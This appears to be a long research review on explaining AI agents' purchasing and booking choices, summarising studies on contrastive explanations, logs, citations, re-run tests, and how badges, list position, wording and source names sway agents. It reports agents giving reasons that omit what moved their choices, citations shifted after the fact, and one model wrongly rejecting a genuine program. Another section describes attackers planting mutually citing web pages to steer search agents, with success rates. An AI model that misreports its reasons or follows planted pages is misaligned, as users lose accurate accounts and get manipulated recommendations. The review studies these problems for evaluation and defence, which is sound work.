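If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the algorithm removes the goals and conditions that lie above both actions in the tree, because they cannot explain the difference. It also leaves out what earlier actions required, on the assumption that the person found those actions unsurprising. It keeps only the factors relevant to the point where the two branches split, which here are that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. When the person names no alternative, the algorithm finds the actions that could have replaced this one and includes every factor that matters for at least one of them.

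The conditions in such an answer are the ones the program checked, but the preferences are weaker as reasons. The algorithm infers that the agent prefers kitchen coffee from the fact that it chose the kitchen when shop coffee was also available, so the stated preference only restates the choice. Winikoff notes that developers can add the underlying values to the tree. A shopping agent would need them, because "I preferred this hotel" doesn't explain to the principal why the agent chose it.

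Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones by generating 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and comparing both kinds of explanation for every action and every valid alternative. Once full explanations exceeded about ten factors, the length of the typical contrastive one stayed roughly constant. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two trees from a planning competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics.

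Winikoff then tested whether people benefited. He kept 104 of 161 responses to an online survey, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none.

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the system had acted correctly. They increased people's sense of understanding the system in only one scenario, and a single positive result in six tests could easily be chance. The two groups rated the quality and level of detail of their explanations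 about the same.

When participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The algorithm had compared using a spatula with throwing the pancake to flip it, so it left out that the first side was cooked. Participants may have been wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all. Winikoff concludes that the alternative should match what the person expects, for example by having the person name it.

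Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put readers off. The systems in the study behaved sensibly, so the results don't show whether a contrastive explanation would help someone notice a bad choice.

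### Agents built from explicit policies

The nurse-rota program by Merhout and Inclezan uses rules, or policies, that carry penalties. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse. To answer a question like the one about Howard's day shift, the program searches for the alternative rota with the lowest total penalty.

For Howard, the search was too large to finish, so the program stopped after five seconds without a new result and used the best rota it had found. It still gave the explanation that "all possible schedules" with Howard on that shift would break a rule, which an unfinished search cannot establish.

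A language model can put such results into readable prose. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, a solver finds the constraints that rule out the alternative the user asks about. The language model then receives these reasons as a diagram in text form and only has to word them. When asked why the course Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 4, it answered correctly and mentioned every reason.

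All these systems need somebody to write down the tree, rules or constraints in advance. That is feasible for a hospital rota, but much harder for an agent whose tasks might range from booking a hotel to buying a pushchair. Winikoff suggests building a model of other agents from their observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to them. The explanation would then describe the model, which may differ from the agent.

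### Tying each claim to evidence

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and passes them to the language model before it writes. The model can then cite a source for each claim, and the principal can look up that source.

Sun (2025), in *CIRR*, describes a recommender that retrieves 20 pieces of evidence, such as past purchases and product attributes, and uses them to rank products. A small language model then writes an explanation with numbered citations. On average, the explanations cited 87% of the retrieved evidence, compared with 71% for another system. An explanation scores highest on this measure by citing everything, which makes it harder to tell which evidence mattered. The 87% average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's sample explanation, which has four citations rather than the roughly 17 that 87% of 20 would give.

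Sun's other measure comes closer to the cause of the choice. CIRR removes the most important piece of evidence and checks how far the match between the explanation and the recommendation falls. It fell by 0.82, against 0.65 for the comparison system. In one case, CIRR recommended a lens adapter partly because it fitted the user's camera, and removing that fact cut the recommendation score by 0.31. But CIRR identifies the most important evidence from attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each input, and Sun lists this as a limitation. Sun also trained the system to do well on closely related measures. The 50 people who tried it rated its explanations 4.3 out of 5 for trustworthiness and particularly liked being able to check the citations.

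*MATRAG* (Mehta, 2026) divides the work among several agents built on GPT-4. One profiles the user, another gathers product facts, a third scores the candidates and writes a chain of reasoning, and a fourth turns that chain into an explanation. A checking module then splits the explanation into claims and counts how many follow from the retrieved facts or the reasoning chain. The share of claims that did was 0.847 for electronics on Amazon, compared with 0.751 for the next-best system.

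This score, which Mehta calls faithfulness, measures whether the data support an explanation's claims. The claim that a laptop is light passes if the specifications confirm it, even if weight played no part in the ranking. Twelve experts gave 87.4% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and trustworthiness, but they could judge only whether an explanation seemed honest. Each request took 5.3 seconds and required six calls to the language model and five database queries. The simplest system in the comparison took 1.2 seconds and required one call.

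*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A citation can be correct without being faithful, because a model may generate an answer first and then look for a document that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can be shifted away from its source. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model first named Heath Ledger, correctly, as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the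 same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of the sentences in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for commercial agents. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly showed no improvement. Similarly, an agent that chose a hotel for its badge could cite a genuine review about its quiet rooms.

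### Re-running the choice with one thing changed

To measure how much the badge mattered, a tester saves the request, the listings and their order, runs the choice several times as it stands, removes the badge, and runs it the same number of times again:

effect of the badge = share of runs that choose the hotel with the badge − share that choose it without

If the agent picks the hotel in 18 of 20 unchanged runs and in 7 of 20 without the badge, the badge raised the hotel's chances of being picked by 55 percentage points. These runs test a counterfactual. If a model only writes "I would have chosen the guesthouse if it had cost £20 less", that is an untested prediction about the model's own behaviour, and it needs to be checked the same way, by rerunning the choice with the lower price.

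The unchanged runs are essential for comparison. In another version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them. The first figure alone would wrongly suggest that the planted words attracted citations. The order of the options needs the same care, because a model that favours whatever comes first will seem to respond to any change that moves an option up the page.

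The tester also has to re-run the model that made the choice. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons language models gave when predicting which products customers would buy again. It hid the features cited in those reasons from separately trained ranking programs to see whether the programs' predictions got worse. This shows whether the features are useful for prediction, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't reveal the language model's own reasoning.

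The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Twenty are enough to detect a large effect, but a tester needs nearly 300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in how often the agent chooses an option. Live prices and availability change between runs, so the tester needs to use saved pages. Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the hotel had both the badge and the top position, and either was enough for the agent to choose it, removing only the badge would not change the choice.

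### Keeping a log

An agent's software can log each search, page opened and option dropped as it happens. A complete, unaltered log shows that these steps took place. It can therefore establish whether the agent ever saw the guesthouse, which an explanation produced afterwards cannot.

Raw logs are too long for most people to read, and asking a language model to summarise one doesn't always work. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, using 548 logs from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. The model failed to summarise 18.1% of the logs even after 20 attempts at each, in some cases because the log was too long for it to process.

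One method splits the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it records in a report whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled and whether the log contains evidence for it. If an agent booking a hotel treats a room as quiet without having read anything about noise, the method labels the requirement "ungrounded". If a page has confirmed late check-in but the agent still acts as if it were unconfirmed, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then writes an explanation using only this report.

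Vineis and colleagues compared the reports with ones that people had compiled by hand from 32 of the logs. For one type of agent, their method got 90% of the entries completely right, compared with 7.5% for a language model that filled in the same form in one go. For another type, their method got only 64% completely right. The method also counts the agent's own reflections as evidence, under a separate label, so a requirement can pass as supported when the only support is something the agent wrote itself.

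For agents that take many steps, logs can reveal problems that older methods miss. *From Features to Actions* (2026) found that methods for scoring the influence of each input gave stable results for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose failures in multi-step runs. In the logs, agents lost track of their situation 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

But a log doesn't show why the agent made its choice. It may prove that the badge was on the page the agent read, but not that the badge affected the choice. Two papers try to trace an action back to its sources. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) looks for the memories, tool results and written thoughts that led to the action, even when nothing went wrong. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) starts from a specific question, because different questions about one action have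 different answers. For example, an auditor may want to know which policy led the agent to use a booking tool, or where it got the reservation number it entered. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it suits commercial agents.

A log takes storage, and it needs protection if it includes pages from the principal's inbox. If the log keeps copies of the listings, it also has the saved pages needed for a re-run.

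| Method | What the output records | What it guarantees | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact explanation | What a model can write about the choice afterwards | Nothing | One more model call; may accept a false premise |
| Written reasoning before the choice | Text that preceded the choice | The text could have influenced the choice | Longer output; may omit what mattered |
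| Explicit weights and requirements | The calculation that made the choice | The same numbers give the same winner | The model may supply wrong numbers; some wishes don't fit a sum |
| Beliefs, desires and intentions, or policies | Conditions and rules in the program | The reasons come from the program itself | Somebody must write the rules in advance |
| Cited evidence | Sources offered for each claim | The reader can look up each source | Extra searches and model calls; the source may not have mattered |
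| Re-running with one change | Choices with and without the change | A measured effect, within the limits of chance | Many runs on saved pages |
| Log | Searches, pages seen and options dropped | The recorded steps took place | Long and private; doesn't show why |

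## What moves an agent's choice besides the person's wishes?

Researchers have run the with-and-without test tens of thousands of times in mock shops, where they control every listing. They randomly assign badges and better places on the page, so over many runs these advantages go to good and bad products alike. If the agent then chooses products more often when they have the badge, the badge caused the difference.

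### A shop where chance sets the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES. It shows eight Amazon listings for one type of product, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, altered prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly tagged some products "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 Remaining" (or another low number). The agent saw a screenshot and bought one product for a person who had stated no particular requirements. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models that their providers have since replaced.

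Because many things changed at once, the researchers used a statistical model, the conditional logit, to separate the effects. Each product gets a score, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. Then:

chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of choosing the product by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The tag raises these to 2.9 to 9, which is a chance of about 24%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

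| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models also favoured lower prices, about as strongly as human shoppers do in other studies. The penalty for "Sponsored" applies only when the position stays the same. A seller who pays for an advert usually gets a better position too, which can more than make up for the tag. (Sponsorship can also reach an agent through its provider's instructions, which raises separate problems.)

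The choice also depended on which AI model the agent ran on. Choosing from the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Someone who asks why her agent chose that Fitbit would rarely expect the provider's choice of AI model to be part of the answer.

### Position on the page

All three models in ACES favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Position still affected the models' choices when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked text list, so the page layout alone can't explain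 the effect.

Different models favour different columns of a page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top one when Google moved it from a preview to its official release. One could defend an agent that trusts the top of a page, since many shops put the most relevant products there, but that doesn't explain either of these differences.

The order in which an agent views products can affect its choice. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, using software called ABxLab that alters web pages before the agent sees them. The agent gets two products in separate browser tabs and puts one in the cart. When ratings and prices were equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first. Claude Sonnet 4 was 24 points less likely,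 and GPT-5 and o3 showed no reliable effect. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost every time, even when the second had a better rating.

Newer models can also be strongly affected by the order of options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between listings for software tools. Given two neutral listings, GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first by 94 points (about 97% to 3%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59 points (roughly 80% to 20%). But in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always chose the first of two identical pairs of headphones at the same price. A test on one kind of page therefore doesn't show which position the same model will favour on another.

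In some tasks, the order of the options has little effect on the choice. When AI agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed only a weak preference for any position, weaker than the preference people showed.

The strength of the effect also depends on what else separates the options. In the headphone test, being listed first offset a price increase of between 1% and about 3% for models that were highly sensitive to price. In ACES, moving from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. This is probably because the headphones differed only in price, so even a small difference decided the choice, whereas the products in ACES differed in many ways and no single difference was decisive. If so, order matters most when options are nearly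 tied, as with laptops A and B, which were 0.02 apart. An agent could pick A because it was listed first but cite its battery life as the reason.

These experiments probably understate how much order matters in real shopping, because their agents can see every option. On a real booking site, the ranking also determines which listings the agent reads, as it did for the Edinburgh hotels.

### One sentence in a listing

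ABxLab also tested ten short sentences that a shop could add under a product's title. Examples include "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had named it a top pick. Cherep and colleagues ran each of 50 product pairs with the sentence on the first product, on the second, and on neither.

When thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs, a sentence raised a product's chance of selection by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 37 for Claude Sonnet 4, 30 for GPT-4.1 and 13 for GPT-5. The sentences had no reliable effect on Llama 4 Maverick or GPT-4o Mini for these pairs. When the researchers matched ratings and prices, the effect on GPT-5 rose to 53 points, so a sentence that otherwise has a small effect on a model can still break a tie. The Wirecutter claim had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim.

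Models from 2026 respond to sales language as well. In *Advertising to Agents*, a listing full of sales text beat a plain one 68% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. Adding made-up statistics and endorsements to the sales text barely changed the result, which suggests that checkable claims had no extra effect on the models' choices. A "Sponsored" label cut the advantage by 29 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26 for GPT-5.4-mini.

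### What a cue is worth in money

Counting choices has a limit. Once two cues both win nearly every time, the count cannot show which is stronger. Buecheler and colleagues solve this by putting a price on each cue. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps, to as much as 26% above the other's, and find the point where the model chooses it only half the time. Let S(g) be the share of choices the product wins when it costs g per cent more than its rival. Then:

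price-equivalent of the cue = the smallest g at which S(g) is one half or less

One half is the threshold because, without a cue or a price difference, each product would be chosen half the time overall. This works only if the researchers balance the trials so that each product has the cue equally often and comes first equally often. But a model that always picks the first option also produces a share of one half, whatever the cue. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option in about 97% of trials, so the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models.

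The main audit tested how seven models chose headphones and coffee machines in 113,472 trials. When GPT-4o chose headphones, six cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal price, so a simple count would have rated them about the same. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6%, for "Only a few left in stock," to 21.4%, for "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." With the best-seller cue, a pair of headphones could cost about $121 before it lost its advantage over an equivalent $100 pair. Even a statement that each unit had a printed serial number won 99% of choices at equal price, but its price-equivalent was only 2%.

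Counting how often an agent chooses the product with each cue can also rank the cues in the wrong order. In one test, one product's listing read "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the first product 72% of the time, less often than it chose a product that was running out of stock. But the wording was worth 22.3% of the price, about fourteen times as much as the low stock.

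GPT-4o dates from 2024. The audit also included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers ran a separate test of Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in 2026. Jev gives a probability for each option and writes no text, so any written reasons for its choices would have to come from another system. These are the price-equivalents for headphones, in per cent:

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
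|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 out of 10 keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The price-equivalent of a cue also depends on how strongly price affects the model's choices, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the model ignored the cue. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the expert-recommended product 75% of the time, but a price difference of 1.6% cancelled the effect. Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. It still favoured the best seller at more than twice the rival's price, but this reflects its indifference to price more than the strength of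 the cue.

The exact percentages are also less reliable than the ranking. Each category had only six pairs of products, and twelve truthful rewrites of a single description moved its price-equivalent from 2.3% to 8.0%. The models could answer only "Left" or "Right", so the audit doesn't show what they would choose after reasoning in writing. The audit also didn't cover travel, where the quietness of a hotel is harder to compare than the specifications of headphones.

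### Cues that are fair reasons

An agent that responds to a cue hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If 100,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good. GPT-4o also responded more to relevant experts. A recommendation for a coffee machine was worth 21.6% of the price when it came from coffee experts, but only 1.9% when it came from audio experts. Some sentences in ABxLab state the terms of sale, such as free shipping or a ban on returns, and an agent that ignored those would serve its principal worse.

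Whether agents should trust the "Overall Pick" tag is harder to judge. In a real shop, the tag may reflect sales and reviews, so trusting it could be reasonable. ACES assigned the tag at random, but the agents had no way to know that. The experiment therefore shows that the tag influenced their choices, but not that they were wrong to trust it.

The influence of order and wording cannot be justified this way. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so if an agent prefers one to the other, the product cannot be the reason. Not every change of wording affects the choice. GPT-4o's choices did not depend on whether a listing gave a share of shoppers as "25%" or "1 in 4".

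This distinction affects what the agent should tell its principal. If a best-seller claim influenced the choice, the agent can say so, and she can decide whether popularity matters to her and whether she believes the seller. If order or wording decided the choice, the agent has no reason to give her that she could accept or reject, so it should tell her that the two products were tied.

Agents can also give a legitimate reason too much weight. In ABxLab, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 81 percentage points with o4 Mini and 62 with GPT-5, compared with 5 for people. Cherep and colleagues note that customer ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality. They also found that larger gaps in price or rating didn't produce much larger effects, as if the models' choices depended mainly on which product was ahead. An agent that explained such a choice with a list of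 weights would misdescribe it, because in a weighted sum a lead of a whole star counts ten times as much as a lead of a tenth of a star.

### The name of the source

A brand or publisher's name can also be a fair reason for a choice, since it carries a reputation, but its influence is hard for the person to see. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models items with the same content under different source names, so the content could not explain a consistent preference for one name. Shop names had more influence where they were relevant. Models chose Best Buy, an American electronics chain, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

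Other results are harder to justify. Some models treated "established in" followed by a year differently from the equivalent age in years. In a test with news stories about 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

Most of the 12 models were small, and all are now old. The larger ones, such as GPT-4.1-Mini, had stronger preferences than the smallest, so there is no reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem.

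The researchers also gave models real offers from different Amazon sellers for the same product. Most of the sellers were little known, so the test mainly measured how models weigh price, ratings and delivery, rather than how they respond to famous names. Without guidance, GPT-4.1-Nano tended to favour high ratings and chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price, while Mistral-Nemo favoured ratings and positive feedback.

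Amazon's algorithm for choosing the default seller, the Buy Box, strongly favours offers that Amazon sells or ships. The models give more weight to price and ratings than the Buy Box does, so even an agent with its own biases may suit a buyer better than Amazon's default.

### What the person's instructions can change

Most of these experiments gave the agent almost no wishes to follow, so cues could easily sway its choice. Clear instructions reduce their influence. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested almost never broke the requirement. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest Amazon offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When they told it to prioritise speed, it chose the fastest delivery 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Even when told to prioritise price, however, the agent passed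 over the cheapest offer in three cases out of ten.

Agents can also give a stated preference too much weight. Cherep and colleagues put one line about the user in the agent's instructions. When it said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the effect of the added sentences almost disappeared. When it said that the user highly valued them, the agents followed the recommendations nearly every time and largely stopped considering price and ratings. A line about a tight budget likewise made price dominate. The agents treated these preferences as all-or-nothing. A woman who tells her agent that she is watching her spending may mean that price should count for a little more, but end up with the cheapest hotel regardless of its reviews.

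Telling an agent to ignore a cue is less effective than telling it what matters. In ACES, an instruction to ignore position made little difference. An instruction to prioritise price made the models more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag, but they still favoured some positions. In *Advertising to Agents*, a warning about sales text reduced its effect by 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no effect on GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller 2026 models sometimes failed to respect even hard limits. GPT-5.4-mini chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small in 21% of cases, and the still smaller GPT-5.4-nano did so in 51%.

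### Pages written to steer the agent

Sellers can use the same methods as the researchers to find out what sways an agent's choice. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model the shop's page and sales figures, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the rewrites made no reliable difference, but one mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was buying.

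An attacker can also publish whole pages for an agent to find. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages that promoted a particular brand, then checked whether the agent's answer recommended it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the brand, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%, and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash in 25.8%. A real attacker would first have to get the pages into the search results, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

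The method of attack mattered as much as the model. Text hidden in a page's code rarely worked, with average success rates of 2.4% or less. A single page posing as an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time. Three pages that appeared to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time, and three pages that cited one another succeeded 37.2% of the time. Adding different sources increased the success rate, but repeating the same source didn't, and a source's rank in the results made little difference.

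Even a faithful explanation may not reveal that an agent relied on bad evidence. Suppose an agent recommends an insurer because an institute, a news site and a forum all favour it, and tells the principal so. If one person wrote all three pages, their agreement is worthless as evidence, but the principal could discover this only by investigating the sources. Checking the citations would not help, because each page does support the agent's claim about it.

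When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the attacks that failed to secure a recommendation still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to examine sources and look for planted content reduced the success rate, but not to zero.

An overly suspicious agent can reject a good option for reasons that have nothing to do with the person's wishes. In a smaller test about software add-ons for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent program, in 8 of 10 cases without an attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, accepting fake add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

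## Do the reasons an agent gives match what moved its choice?

An agent's stated reasons partly match what moved its choice. When researchers control the listings, they know what moved a choice and can compare it with what the model wrote. In the one large test on hotels, the models' reasons broadly followed the measured causes but almost never mentioned a hotel's place in the list, which also affected the choice. Most other tests of faithfulness use exam questions or matters of opinion, so there is little direct evidence on shopping.

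### Three tests of a stated reason

One test adds a cue and checks whether the reasons mention it. Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 hotel requests, first with plain listings and then with a "Travellers' favourite" badge on a hotel the agent had passed over. The agent switches to the hotel with the badge in 40 cases, and its reasons name the badge in 10 of those 40. Then:

disclosure rate = switched choices whose reasons name the cue ÷ all switched choices = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

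The 60 choices that stayed the same don't count, because an agent doesn't need to mention a badge that had no effect. Some of the 40 that switched may not count either. If about 5 of those would have switched on a second run without any badge, the badge caused only 35 switches, and the rate could be as high as 10 in 35, or 29%.

The disclosure rate can mislead on its own. A second agent that switches only 4 times and never mentions the badge has a rate of zero, which looks worse than the first agent's 25%. But the badge moved only 4 of the second agent's choices without being mentioned, compared with 30 for the first.

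Another test starts from a reason the agent gave. If the agent says it chose a hotel for its quiet rooms, the tester edits the listing so that the rooms face a busy street, then runs the choice again. If the agent now books something else, quiet was necessary. Quiet was sufficient if the agent still chooses the hotel after the tester restores the quiet rooms and removes the hotel's other attractions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares necessity and sufficiency with the features that models rank in their own explanations. The researchers tried 13 ways of asking for those features and kept the one with the most repeatable answers, so the reasons a model reports depend partly on how it is asked.

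A provider could run such checks before showing the reasons. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tried this with a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. Checking raised the share of its "what if" statements that would have flipped the decision from 41% to 58%, so about four in ten still failed. A score for how well the explanations adapted when the researchers removed evidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

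The last test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the agent will do in an altered case. Someone who reads that the agent was looking for a quiet hotel under £150 should expect it to choose the guesthouse if the guesthouse were on a quieter street. The tester then makes that change and checks whether the agent chooses the guesthouse. Readers who haven't seen the explanation should make predictions too, for comparison, since anybody can guess that a price cut makes the agent more likely to choose a hotel.

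*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses other AI models as readers and finds that a model's explanations help them predict its answers. It calls an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. The readers were much less accurate than a reader who knew the model's usual answers could have been, so the model's inconsistency doesn't account for most of their errors.

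An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the agent may drop the hotel once the rooms become noisy, which supports the reason it gave. If it also would not have preferred the hotel to the guesthouse without the badge, its reason is correct but incomplete.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues applied the cue test to written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning itself short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. How often it changed varied widely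 from task to task.

Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic tested two in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's stated opinion or a visual pattern. How often models disclosed the hint varied with their design, their training and the kind of hint, so no single rate describes reasoning models in general.

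A personal agent picks up its principal's preferences from her files but rarely meets exam hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers planted signs of the user's leanings in a profile, emails, Slack messages, notes or browsing history.

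These signs appeared either in the user's message or in what a tool returned, as when an agent opens an inbox. They were either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. To exclude views the model already held, the researchers counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm side without the planted material.

They also set a stricter standard than a mention, requiring the reasoning to include a decision to tailor the answer to the user. A model fails this standard if it notes a user's conservative views and then argues the conservative case throughout without ever connecting the two.

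On average, the models followed the planted preference in 43% to 58% of answers under every arrangement. But all 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The exact rates depend on which AI model judges the transcripts. A second judge found more disclosure in every model but reproduced the main findings.

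Instructions helped only a little. When Gema and colleagues told the 15 models to attribute information to its source, the gap in silent tailoring between preferences from a tool and preferences in the message narrowed for seven of them. For Qwen 3.5, it narrowed mostly because the model silently tailored more often when the preference was in the message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

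The woman booking in Edinburgh would probably want her agent to use her old email about a noisy room. But the agent may give quiet a high weight because of that email and never write that down. She then couldn't reply that the complaint was about one bad night next to a building site. The test used opinions, though, so the rates for hotels could be quite different.

### Stated reasons for choosing a product

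*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Twelve models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5, each chose among five invented hotels for a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. The researchers randomly assigned each hotel's rating, number of reviews, price, place in the list and several other attributes. Each model named a hotel and then gave its reason in a sentence or two.

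A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. The researchers divided the size of each attribute's effect by the total for all attributes to get its share of influence, which was 35.7% for the rating and 33.8% for the price. They then searched 35,223 reasons for words that referred to each attribute.

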